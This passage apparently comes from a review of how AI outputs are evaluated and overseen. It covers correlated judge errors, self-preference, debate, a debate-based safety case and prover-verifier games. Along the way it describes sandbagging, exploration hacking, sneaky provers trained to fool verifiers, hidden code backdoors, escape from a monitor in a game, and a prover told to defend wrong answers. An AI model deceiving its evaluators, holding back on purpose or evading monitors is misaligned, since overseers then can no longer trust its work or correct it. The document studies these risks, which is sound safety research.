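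The formula also shows that better accuracy can reduce joint misses more than a modest gain in diversity does. Lowering the correlation from 0.5 to 0.4 reduces joint misses from 12% to 10.4%. Halving both miss rates while the correlation stays at 0.5 reduces joint misses to 5.5%.

A capable proposer corrects the errors it detects, so a similar evaluator is likely to miss the ones that remain.

### How often models make the same mistakes

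Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong options would have matched 33% of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the match rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

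Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also did so, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. Mistakes in the answer keys could account for some of this agreement, since two models that were right would then appear to share an error.

Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company as the grader, because the grader marked a wrong answer correct whenever it had given the same one. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models, which lost credit for right answers to questions the grader had got wrong.

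A judge can also favour models that resemble it, even if they come from a different company. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judges mark answers from 39 models without an answer key. They measured the similarity of two models by how much more their answers agreed than their accuracy would predict. Even after controlling for accuracy, they found that all nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. For example, Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama was ten points more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions. They also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

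In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families on three tasks. In two of them, the models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, they chose the more plausible of two hypotheses. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people.

Kohli converted the average correlation φ between the judges' errors into an effective number of votes. For k judges, this is

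k / [1 + (k − 1)φ].

On the first task, the correlation φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes (9/(1 + 8 × 0.391)). At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 (1/0.391).

| Task | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Shortfall from independent voting | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 72.0% | 71.8% | 22.0 points | 2.2 |
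| Sentence pairs, second set | 77.7% | 84.2% | 14.0 points | 2.4 |
| Choice of hypothesis | 88.7% | 91.2% | 7.6 points | 2.5 |

Better ways of weighting the judges' votes closed at most 11% of the shortfall, even when the method could use the correct answers. On the first task, unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time. Nine equally accurate but independent judges would almost never have all been wrong together.

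The comparison with the best single judge is somewhat unfair to the panel, because a developer without labels would not know which judge to choose. Individual judges ranged from 64% to 72% on the first task, so the panel at least protected against choosing a poor one. People also often disagree on the sentence tasks, and the models called too many pairs contradictory, so some of their shared "errors" may reflect a different reading of the task. But the panel was also worth only about two votes when it chose between pairs of AI answers, so the overlap also occurs outside the sentence tasks.

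### Whether models favour their own work

A model judging its own answers may appear to favour them because it misses the same errors it made when writing them. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors, then rank all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote each one. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges placed the same answer. All eight judges favoured their own answers, including those whose answers ranked among the weakest. In simulated consultations with patients, the effect was about half as large.

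This method holds the quality of the answer constant, but it can't show which judge was right. A commenter on *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations*, an early report of self-preference, suggested that a model grades an answer by, in effect, answering the question again. A copy of the model that wrote the answer would be more likely to reach the same answer, and so would favour its own work without recognising it. For instance, a model that is wrong about a drug would recommend the drug and also rank that recommendation highly.

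Human ratings give a better standard of quality. *Play Favorites* (2025) compared nine judges' scores with expert ratings of more than 5,000 answers. Some judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored their own answers and those of related models too highly.

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) separated a judge's favouritism towards its own answers from the effect of question difficulty. They measured how often a judge voted for its own answer when it was worse than a rival's, then replaced that answer with an equally inferior one from a third model and measured again. They counted as self-preference only how much more often the judge voted for its own answer. By this measure, about half of the earlier findings they repeated were no longer statistically significant, because judges were often just uncertain about questions they had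 got wrong.

The excess remained for some judges on one set of open-ended questions. The three smallest Qwen2.5 judges had none, but those with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters favoured their own inferior answers by 5, 9 and 12 percentage points. The larger judges made fewer such mistakes overall, but favouritism accounted for a larger share of them.

Hiding the author's name from the judge is a sensible precaution, though findings on its effect conflict. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models judged selections of story requirements, which carry no writing style. Self-preference disappeared when the models did not know who had made a selection. A selection scored higher when labelled as the judge's own and lower when labelled as another model's, whether or not the label was true. But in Ansari and colleagues' study,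 revealing the real authors slightly reduced self-preference.

Developers now train models to have a particular character, which could give an evaluator another reason to favour models like itself. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (November 2026), Garg had models with different trained characters score the same stories. A judge's character shifted its scores, but judges only slightly favoured stories from their own character or model family. Judges were also no better at recognising an author model's character when it came from their own family. Judges on a panel who share a character may therefore all skew their scores in the same direction, whichever model is the author, and this would not show up as favouritism.

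### Two debaters with the same blind spots

When one model plays both sides of a debate, as Irving and colleagues proposed, the debaters have the same weights, so the critic lacks whatever knowledge the proposer lacks.

Opposed rewards give the critic a reason to search for faults, but no new knowledge. The faulty tree program treats n as the smallest possible sum. A critic with the same false belief could miss the error when reading that line. But if its reward depends on finding a failing input, it has reason to try small cases such as "3 3", where adding up the subtree sizes gives 5 instead of 3. If both debaters misread the problem statement in the same way, however, every example the critic tried would seem to confirm the program.

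Chang and Chang (2026) argue more generally in *TRACE* that a model checking its own reasoning is likely to produce text similar to what it produced before, so its agreement with itself may reveal more about the model than about the world. They add that giving the model an adversarial role makes different text likely, including objections it would not otherwise have raised. Their argument is based on how language models generate text and doesn't establish how many shared blind spots such a role can overcome.

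There is some evidence that a model can find mistakes made by a copy of itself. The debaters in Elasky and colleagues' experiments were better at checking solutions than at producing them, so they could recognise some wrong solutions despite sometimes writing wrong ones themselves. The critics could agree with the proposer and were not rewarded in training for opposing it, so the result doesn't measure what opposed rewards add.

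If a judge must choose between two debaters' answers, the verdict is wrong whenever both answers are wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) proves more generally that the accuracy of any scheme that selects one model's answer can't exceed the share of questions that at least one of the models gets right. A critic that can reject an answer without proposing another avoids this limit if it can detect the error.

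The judge may share the debaters' blind spots too. In Kenton and colleagues' main experiment, the judge and both debaters were Gemini models. *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, by Zahraei, Wang and colleagues, found that judges gave higher scores to arguments that matched beliefs instilled by training, even when told to judge only the rhetoric. A bare assertion of such a belief could outscore a well-made argument against it. So if all three models share a false belief, the debater arguing against it must find an objection it has little reason to think of, then convince a judge inclined to reject that objection.

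A critic from another model family might have information the proposer lacks. But the two sides would no longer be equally capable, and the stronger one might win some debates when it is wrong.

### Choosing a check that fails differently

Using an evaluator from a different model family helps only a little. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of models from 15 open models in five families, using probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity to predict whether it represents a claim as true. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of models mattered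 far more than whether they came from different families.

Developers should therefore choose a second evaluator mainly for its accuracy, then count how many known faults both evaluators miss. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring errors separately for each combination of judge and judged model. Choosing a second evaluator from a different model family still helps avoid self-preference.

Researchers can detect some shared errors without labels. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If two evaluators each accept both claims, they must share an error. Counting these cases gives only a minimum number of shared errors, because it misses cases where both evaluators accept the false claim and reject the true one, which involves no contradiction.

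Running a program gives a different kind of evidence. As Shu points out, a partial test suite misses faults on inputs it doesn't include, whereas a model can miss a fault because the code looks plausible. Suppose the first evaluator misses 20% of faults and a test suite misses 30%. If their errors are independent, only 6% of faults get past both. That is half as many as in the earlier example, where the second model was more accurate than this test suite but its errors were correlated with the first evaluator's.

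That independence depends on where the tests come from. The judge that accepted the tree program had traced the sample inputs, so running those samples would have missed the fault too. A model that writes both a program and its tests can build the same misunderstanding into both. Tests from another source, or a comparison with a slow but simple program that tries every possible tree, would be more independent.

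Withholding context from an evaluator takes almost no effort. The evaluator can work in a fresh conversation, without seeing the author's name, the proposer's private reasoning or the consequences of the verdict. But it still needs the facts that determine whether the work is right. For example, an evaluator that doesn't know a user asked for certain files to be deleted may wrongly report the deletion as harmful.

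Human spot checks can reveal errors that all the models share. Human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on Kohli's measure, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. This comparison favours people because the annotators' majority answer was also treated as the right answer, so an error made by most of them would not have counted as an error.

Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when a model is no better than the system it judges, no statistical correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

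Errors that all the evaluators share produce no disagreement, so people should check some outputs that every evaluator passed, as well as those on which the evaluators disagreed. If 3% of the unanimous passes are wrong, checking 100 of them at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one error, provided the checkers can recognise it.

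## What can be done when outputs cannot be checked directly

Spot checks find errors only if the person checking can recognise them. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a conference talk, gives the example of asking an AI system for a long report on public policy or a scientific experiment. People who don't understand the science or its implications can't give useful feedback on such a report. Research plans are also hard to check because nobody knows whether a plan will work until someone carries it out, and a value judgement may have no correct answer.

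Developers train models even on tasks whose outputs cannot be checked directly. Elasky and colleagues note that training in areas such as creative writing and experiment design relies heavily on labels from human experts and ratings from other models. Developers can measure the error rates of those rating models only on tasks whose outputs can be checked directly.

### When the error rates come from other tasks

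Suppose an evaluator passes 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones on mathematics problems. A developer then uses it to grade research plans, and it passes 80% of them. Correcting for the known error rates gives (0.8 − 0.2)/(0.9 − 0.2), so about 86% of the plans appear to be good. But a bad plan may be harder to spot than a wrong answer to a mathematics problem. If the evaluator still passes 90% of good plans but also passes 60% of bad ones, only 67% of the plans are good. If it passes 80% of bad plans, none of the plans are good. The developer sees the same pass rate in all three cases. On a checkable task, a few fresh labels would show which case applies, but nobody can supply those labels for the research plans.

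Evaluators will probably make more errors on plans than on calculations or programs, because they can redo a calculation or run a program but have to judge a plan largely by how sensible it looks. Elasky and colleagues chose programming problems and puzzles because they could measure correctness there. They hypothesize that their results carry over to tasks that are harder to check, but say this needs further work.

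A model's good behaviour on one kind of task may not carry over to another either. Geoffrey Irving, first author on the original debate proposal, gave an example in a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed on the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Around 2022, Irving worked on Sparrow, a DeepMind model that had learned to answer factual questions without saying racist things. When the team also trained it to write poetry, it still answered questions acceptably but readily wrote racist poems. Reed suggested that more capable models would generalise better. Irving thought this might be true, but said that developers rely on it too much.

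Researchers can measure transfer up to a point by choosing tasks that experts can check but the judges can't. Cotra proposed this approach in 2021. It is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between the judges' and the experts'. The non-expert judges reach verdicts with the model's help, and researchers compare those verdicts with the experts' answers to see how often the judges are right. Sandwiching can't test judges on questions that are too hard for the experts, which are the questions where developers most need a substitute for expert judgement.

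### What an answer key leaves out

Even on checkable tasks, measured error rates are only as reliable as the answer key. When Elasky and colleagues looked for test material, they found that most benchmarks were either too easy for current models or had unreliable labels. They had already run into unreliable labels in their earlier study, which had broken tests.

Suppose 5% of the verdicts in an answer key are wrong, and an evaluator is right 98% of the time, with mistakes unrelated to the key's. The two will agree on 0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.05, or about 93%, of the outputs. If the evaluator is scored against the key, it will appear to make more than three times as many mistakes as it does. In 72% of the disagreements, the key is wrong and the evaluator is right.

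Developers with a strong evaluator should therefore read its disagreements with the answer key before counting them as errors. Debate transcripts can make this easier, because a critic may name a particular input and the output it should produce, which a person can compare with the benchmark's test. Reading disagreements won't reveal mistakes that the evaluator and the key share. This is a risk for benchmarks like the programming one Elasky and colleagues used, because language models wrote its test cases.

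A correct answer key can still produce misleading scores if it covers only the final answer. Suppose a model says that 91 is not prime because it ends in 1. The answer is right, since 91 is 7 × 13, but the same reasoning would rule out 11 and 31, which are prime. An evaluator that rejects this solution is scored as making a false rejection. If a critic exposes the bad reasoning and the judge votes against the solution, the judge is scored as misled.

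Suppose that 70 of 100 solutions have the right answer, but ten of those 70 reach it by bad reasoning. An evaluator that judges reasoning perfectly will reject those ten along with the 30 wrong answers, so it will score 90% against an answer key. An evaluator that ignores the reasoning but recognises every right answer will score 100%. On a research report with no answer key, the first evaluator would be far more useful, because readers have to judge the report mostly by its reasoning. Choosing evaluators by their scores on final answers can therefore favour the less useful one.

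### Break the question down, or measure something else

Supporters of debate respond that a judge who can't assess a whole report may still be able to assess one claim in it. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) describe what such a debate should achieve when there is no answer key. They imagine a complete debate in which the debaters make every possible argument and counterargument, and human judges assess every line of argument. With ten possible moves at each of six turns, that would be a million lines, and a real debate follows only one of them.

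Debate replaces the question of whether an answer is right with two others: whether the complete debate would reach the right answer, and whether the real debate reaches the same answer as the complete one. Mathematicians can work on the second question, but the first still depends on people and on the subject.

Buhl and colleagues give reasons why even a complete debate might fail. Some truths may be hard to defend step by step, such as an experienced researcher's sense of which project is promising. Some false claims may be easy to defend, because a debater can use a word in different senses in different places. For example, a debater might argue that a drug is "safe" because it caused no deaths, and that doctors can prescribe a "safe" drug without monitoring for side effects. Judges who each see only one of these claims won't notice the switch. Cross-examination can expose it, but prover-estimator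 debate, the protocol Buhl and colleagues have in mind, doesn't include cross-examination.

The case against relying on debate here is that nobody can tell whether the judges are choosing the truer side or the more persuasive one. AI systems already persuade people better than human experts do, according to Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026). If two debaters are equally persuasive, their skill might not affect the result, but only if both sides are equally easy to argue, and a simple falsehood may be easier to defend than a complicated truth.

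A model trained against a fixed independent evaluator can also learn outputs that satisfy only that evaluator. Irving compares training against a fixed reward to training a Go program against a fixed, weak opponent. The program learns moves that work only against that opponent and loses badly to a strong one. In debate, the opponent improves along with the proposer, but the judge may not.

Developers can also measure something about the author instead of the work. In July 2026, Steinhardt (2026), in *Foundation Models for Oversight*, proposed training an AI assistant that turns questions about a model into experiments written as Python programs. One such question is whether a model sandbags, meaning that it deliberately does worse when it thinks someone is testing it. The example program works as follows:

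1. A model writes 20 tasks of a chosen kind, such as coding problems of moderate difficulty.
2. The model under study does each task twice, once with a label marking it as a safety evaluation and once without.
3. Another model rates the skill of every reply from 0 to 10.
4. The program reports sandbagging if the average rating is more than 1.5 points lower with the label.

The assistant would learn to predict the results of many such programs. Steinhardt argues that this training data can never be wrong, because running a program shows its result. The data is correct about the result, but the program may not measure what its author intended. In this example, the result depends on another model's ratings of skill, so errors in those ratings affect it. The comparison removes only the errors that affect both sets of replies equally.

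A developer could use this method to find out whether the author of a research plan tends to sandbag or deceive, but an honest author can still write a bad plan. Steinhardt claims only that the method covers well-defined questions about a model, which leaves out many questions of value.

Debate and measurement can each help with part of a question that involves value judgements. Suppose a city asks an AI system whether to close a street to cars. Debaters can dispute how much traffic would move to other streets, and a judge can check the evidence. Whether quieter streets are worth longer journeys is a value judgement. A developer can measure how often an evaluator agrees with residents about it, but the evaluator could agree with them and still be wrong. Buhl and colleagues leave value judgements out of their safety case.

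### A safety case built on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, sketched one for an AI system that is somewhat more capable than people and does AI research inside the company that built it. They focus on the danger of sabotage, for example through false results.

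In the example, the system works in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, and it works for 12 hours on what would take people one or two weeks. It then returns something like a research paper, and the developers reset the data centre. A second copy, which can't run code, advises the developers. It needs a separate safety case because it might manipulate them. The safety case for the research system has four steps.

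Buhl and colleagues want training to produce good debaters, meaning that neither could gain much by playing differently. Showing this requires a proof that debaters with realistic computing power can play this well, and evidence that training finds such debaters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' proof for prover-estimator debate is practical only for very small splits, and Guan and Hou's small models did not learn to play the protocol well.

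A model might also hold back on purpose, for example by never using a certain good counterargument so that training can't reinforce it. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking, and they don't yet know how to rule it out. One proposed test is to keep the proposer fixed and train the critic further. If the proposer's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that the proposer had not been holding back. But the reward may also stay high because the critic is holding back.

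**Good debaters give mostly correct answers.** This step requires that the real debate closely match the complete debate, and that the complete debate reach the truth. It also requires stability, meaning that small errors in the probabilities don't change the answer. Buhl and colleagues say that prover-estimator debate gives no answer when a question is unstable, so instability makes the system less useful but not less safe.

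People can't judge every debate, so a model predicts their verdicts. Random mistakes should average out over training, but systematic ones won't. Developers can look for systematic mistakes by running trial debates on questions with known answers, which again raises the problem of whether the results transfer to questions without known answers. The model that predicts people's verdicts could also deliberately misrepresent them. Buhl and colleagues expect reliable human judgement to be one of the hardest parts of the case to secure.

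A system might behave well in training and differently afterwards. To keep it honest, the developers continue to run debates on its actions and retrain it while it is in use. They also train a copy of the system to check each finished paper, run several debates on the paper, and use the paper only if it passes every time.

If a flawed paper has a 20% chance of passing each debate, and the debates are independent, it has about a 0.03% chance of passing five. A sound paper with a 95% chance of passing each debate has about a 77% chance of passing all five. But the same debaters and judge take part every time, so if they share a blind spot, a flawed paper that passes once may pass every time.

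**A few errors can't cause a disaster.** Debate training can at best keep the share of wrong actions below some limit ε. If ε is 0.1% and the system takes 10,000 actions before a reset, ten of them may be wrong. Buhl and colleagues assume that a hostile system would choose those ten to do as much damage as possible, so the case holds only if causing a disaster would take more than ten. The isolation and regular resets are meant to ensure this.

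The table lists what developers would still need to find out:

| Premise | Support so far | What still needs measuring |
|---|---|---|
| Training finds good debaters | A proof that good play is possible, under conditions | Whether ordinary training reaches it in a realistic time |
| The debaters don't hold back | Ideas for tests | How much reward they are forgoing |
| The real debate matches the complete one | A proof that assumes stability | The share of real research questions that are stable |
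| People judge small claims without systematic error | Experiments on questions with known answers | Their error on questions without known answers, and how much error is acceptable |
| The model predicts people's verdicts accurately | Proposed tests of whether it could deceive | Its error on the questions used in training |
| Honesty lasts during use | Continued training | Whether retraining happens often enough |
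| A few errors are tolerable | Isolation and resets | How many wrong actions a disaster would take |

Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument based on debate. Their sketch of one is most useful as a list of what is missing. It also shows that developers who use debate don't need an answer key for each research paper, but still need good estimates of how people judge, how models explore and how much damage a few actions can do.

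*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises safety cases of this general kind for departing from established practice in safety-critical industries. Engineers in those industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, whereas alignment researchers have often used one to justify a system after building it. The continued training in Buhl and colleagues' plan addresses one hazard during use but does not involve searching for new ones.

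### Oversight as the capability gap grows

Buhl and colleagues assume that the system is not extremely superhuman. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues estimated how oversight would fare as the system pulls further ahead of its overseer. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to defeat oversight:

- *Debate:* two debaters argue for opposite answers, and the overseer judges.
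- *Mafia:* five villagers try to identify one hidden enemy among them.
- *Backdoor Code:* a model hides a fault in a program that still passes its tests, and the overseer looks for it.
- *Wargames:* a model tries to escape from a fictional AI company while a monitor tries to stop it.

The researchers rated the players with Elo scores, the system used in chess. If two players' scores differ by d points, the weaker one should win with probability 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)). A player 400 points behind should therefore win one game in 11. Each model had a general score, based on people's votes in Chatbot Arena, and separate scores for how well it played each side of each game. They then estimated how the scores in each game rise with general ability.

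They used these estimates to study nested oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which supervises a still stronger one. Suppose a direct attempt to supervise a much stronger model would succeed 30% of the time, while each of two smaller steps would succeed 80% of the time. Both steps must succeed, so the chance of success is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. Each extra step makes the gaps between models smaller but adds another chance of failure.

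With the best number of steps and a gap of 400 points in general ability, the estimated success rates were 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. The rates generally fell as the gap grew. Elasky and colleagues cite Debate's rate as the highest of the four, but it is only 1.7 percentage points above the 50% a judge would get by picking a side at random, whereas random play almost never wins the other games.

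The trends are more favourable to debate than that figure. On the questions about common misconceptions, judges with greater general ability did better, and more capable debaters were no better at misleading a given judge. Engels and colleagues expected the second result because the debaters oppose each other. More capable judges also did better on two of the other three sets of questions, but results on the remaining set were mostly flat.

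Backdoor Code provides evidence that more capable models write better code, but not that they hide faults better. They beat the overseer more often only because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely to get past the overseer than those of less capable models.

These figures are rough extrapolations. Engels and colleagues assumed that scores keep rising with general ability, although they expect scores in any game to level off once players have mastered it. The models tried to defeat oversight because they were told to. The debaters always opposed each other, but advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge. Every game also had a definite winner, whereas an overseer reading a research plan might never find out that it had been deceived.

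Even a low failure rate matters when oversight is repeated many times and a single failure is permanent. If each round of oversight succeeds 99% of the time, the chance of having avoided failure drops to about half after 69 rounds.

### Yudkowsky and Irving

In August 2026, at the ILIAD III conference, Irving discussed these problems for 90 minutes with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about superintelligent AI. Irving had recently become chief scientist of Resolution, a new organisation that studies how to align superintelligence. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), they began by taking turns to state beliefs that the other might reject, using the height of a raised hand to show how strongly they disagreed. Yudkowsky first claimed that current human institutions, or any that closely resemble them, cannot align superintelligence, and Irving signalled strong disagreement.

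They disagree less about how well existing methods work. Irving told 80,000 Hours in June that nobody can prove, even in a simplified setting, that any current method of scalable oversight would keep working for superintelligent systems. He said obfuscated arguments could make the alternatives to debate fail too. He also thinks AI development should already have slowed down.

Irving doesn't think today's experiments are good evidence about whether debate would work with a superintelligent model. People can argue for hours and exchange hundreds of points, but current models' arguments lose accuracy and coherence after a few turns. He expects a superintelligent model not to have this problem, so its debates may succeed or fail for reasons that don't yet show up in tests.

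Yudkowsky has argued that people can't tell good ideas about alignment from bad ones. If he is right, rewarding an AI system for alignment research that people approve of may teach it to produce research that merely sounds convincing. Debate would help only if the debaters could reduce the question to claims that people judge well. Buhl and colleagues' safety case relies on the same premise about human judgement, and a mistake would matter most in alignment research.

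Irving, a co-author of that safety case, accepts that this is a serious problem. He has written that systematic human bias could make even the complete debate give wrong answers, and that people like to be optimistic about new safety schemes. But he thinks researchers may be able to design debates that tolerate some kinds of systematic error.

Irving sees reason for optimism because researchers can study some of the obstacles before superintelligence arrives. They can design small experiments that reproduce an obstacle, or describe it mathematically and prove which methods overcome it. AI systems can speed up the mathematical work because a computer can check a proof. Irving also thinks a model with good enough values might help train a better successor, which would do the same in turn. He considers it equally possible that a method cannot sustain this improvement and fails however carefully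 developers apply it.

Checkable proofs answer part of Yudkowsky's objection, because a proof checker can verify a proof without anyone judging whether it sounds convincing. But the checker can't determine whether the proof's assumptions describe a real superintelligent system, so people still have to judge that. The two men therefore differ mainly on whether people and institutions can make such judgments well enough, and none of the experiments so far has tested that.

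*Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) summarises the views of Christiano, who proposed debate with Irving and Amodei. He thinks better evaluators will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. The hope is that AI systems will find a solution themselves. People, or AI systems they have reason to trust, would then have to judge whether that solution is sound.

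## Designs that combine a critic with a separate judge

Some designs reward a critic or a judge for being accurate or useful instead of for winning. They fall between independent evaluation, where the evaluator gains nothing from its verdict, and judged debate, where the critic gains whenever the judge votes against the answer, even if the answer is right.

| Who examines the answer | What its reward depends on | Does the reward need ground truth? |
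|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluator | Nothing | There is no reward |
| Critic that assists human graders | How highly people rate its criticism | No, but known faults make the ratings more reliable |
| Critic that helps the proposer revise | Whether the revised answer is correct | Yes |
| Verifier in a prover-verifier game | Whether it scores right solutions above wrong ones | Yes |
| Critic in a judged debate | Whether the judge rejects the answer | No |

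A critic has no reason to attack good work if its reward depends on accuracy, but then someone must know which answers are right.

*Critique-RL* (2025) describes how to train a critic first to detect errors, then to suggest revisions that lead to a correct answer. A critic can be weaker than the model it helps. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a model that solved 40% of the problems from two years of the AIME competition commented on the answers of a model that solved 71.7%. The stronger model then solved 75%, or two more problems out of 60.

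*Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026) describes a design for questions that have no agreed answer to reward. Several agents with different views of knowledge argue and revise their positions, and a separate adjudicator scores the exchange using a system of logic and a system of ethics the user chooses. The adjudicator's values largely determined the direction of the debates, so its verdict shows how the arguments fare under those values. An adjudicator with other values might favour another side.

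### Prover-verifier games

Training a model only to reach right answers can make its work harder to check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports this effect in a model trained at OpenAI on school mathematics problems. As training continued, the model solved each problem in several ways within one answer, and its text became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

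Their remedy was a game between a prover, which writes solutions, and a much smaller verifier, which scores them. The prover is one model with two possible instructions. In its helpful role it should write right solutions that the verifier accepts, and in its sneaky role it should write wrong ones that the verifier accepts. Each round of training has two steps:

1. The verifier learns from an answer key to score right solutions above wrong ones. Its examples include solutions from the provers of earlier rounds.
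2. The prover learns to earn high scores from the verifier in whichever role it has.

Suppose the prover writes four solutions to one problem. The rewards that worked best would be:

| Solution | Verifier's score, relative to the average | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Wrong | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Right | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong | −3 | −1 | −1 |

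A right solution that fails to convince the verifier therefore earns a helpful prover no more than a wrong one.

Over the rounds, the helpful prover solved more problems, and people judged its solutions more accurately. The verifier also became harder to fool, which Kirchner and colleagues tested by training new sneaky provers against it. A verifier with a hundredth of the prover's training compute resisted all of them after the first rounds, while one with a thousandth remained vulnerable until the fourth round. In a pilot study with design flaws, people became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes, which suggests that what fools a small model also tends to fool people.

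The verifier reads one solution at a time, without seeing an opponent's reply. The sneaky prover supplies difficult examples during training, and afterwards a user needs only the helpful prover and the verifier. The method therefore takes little compute to use, but it depends on an answer key. It also failed when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, and when the two were the same size. An equally large prover may be able to predict the verifier's mistakes too well.

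Making solutions legible also reduced accuracy, an effect Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. The helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be right. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) avoided the tax by dividing the work between two models. A solver learns to get the right answer, and a translator rewrites its solution in a form the verifier can check, without changing the answer. The solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a prover trained in the ordinary game.

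That last comparison may make the new method look better than it is, because the ordinary prover could not reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee used small models and did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. A faithful translator also preserves the solver's wrong answers, so users still need the verifier to reject them.

### Questioning one answer, and abstaining

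A developer can borrow the prover and verifier without training either. In May 2026, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, described a procedure for deciding which of a model's answers to report:

1. The prover commits to an answer and supports it with three to five claims that can each stand or fall alone.
2. The verifier accepts the argument, rejects it, or challenges the claim it finds weakest.
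3. After a challenge, the prover defends that claim or changes its answer, and the verifier decides again, up to 12 times.
4. The system reports the answer with confidence only if the verifier accepts it and the prover has never changed it. Otherwise it abstains, and a person or a stronger model can take over.

They tested this on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with multiple-choice answers. Coverage is the share of questions on which the system reports an answer with confidence:

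| Prover and method | Coverage | Accuracy of reported answers | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, questioned by Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 84.2% | About 3 |
| The same, with at least one challenge required | 65% | 89.9% | About 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 asked eight times, reporting only unanimous answers | 72% | 91.5% | 8 |
| GPT-5.4, questioned by GPT-5.4-mini | 43% | 97.6% | About 3 |

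The first pair was right on only 52.2% of the questions it held back, so the verifier's decisions were informative. But asking Sonnet eight times worked better for users who can make that many calls. It returned about six wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with about 12 for the three-call version. The two methods also make partly different mistakes. Answers that were unanimous and survived a required challenge made up 54% of the total, and 96.3% of them were right.

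The method broke down on Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of expert questions, where the answers that Haiku accepted from Sonnet were right 15.2% of the time and the others about 22%. Haiku may have challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it couldn't assess. With GPT-5.5 as prover and Gemini 3.1 Pro as verifier, reported answers were right 59.0% of the time and the others 31.0%. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that a breakdown like the one with Haiku and Sonnet can warn developers without ground truth, but developers need questions with known answers to detect that accepted answers are less accurate than rejected ones.

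Sedoc and colleagues assume that the prover defends the answer it believes. Zhang and colleagues later told Sonnet to defend wrong answers, and Haiku accepted 6.1% of them. When Sonnet also knew that the verifier was a smaller model, Haiku accepted 9.1%, though the difference could be due to chance. In a run where Sonnet answered honestly, Haiku accepted seven of Sonnet's 47 mistaken first answers, or 15%. These rates don't show that deception is easier to catch than error, because the deceptive prover had to defend a wrong answer to every question, including easy ones, while honest mistakes occur mostly on hard questions, where Haiku is also likely to be weak.

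### When a person's questions justify acceptance

Zhang and colleagues also asked when a person who questions a single model has good grounds to believe it. Their September 2026 account treats the conversation as an interactive proof, in which a limited verifier tests the claims of a powerful prover. Four conditions keep the chance of accepting a false claim below a chosen limit δ:

- Each check that counts as evidence has a known maximum chance q of passing a false claim, whatever the model replies.
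- The person carries out each check correctly with at least a known probability c, even if the model presents its replies in a confusing way.
- The claim stays the same throughout. If the model revises its answer, the review starts again.
- The person fixes in advance how much evidence is enough, and rejects the claim if a check fails or time runs out.

The model's honesty matters only for getting true claims accepted, since an unhelpful model can make any review fail. Clarifying questions are allowed but don't count as evidence.

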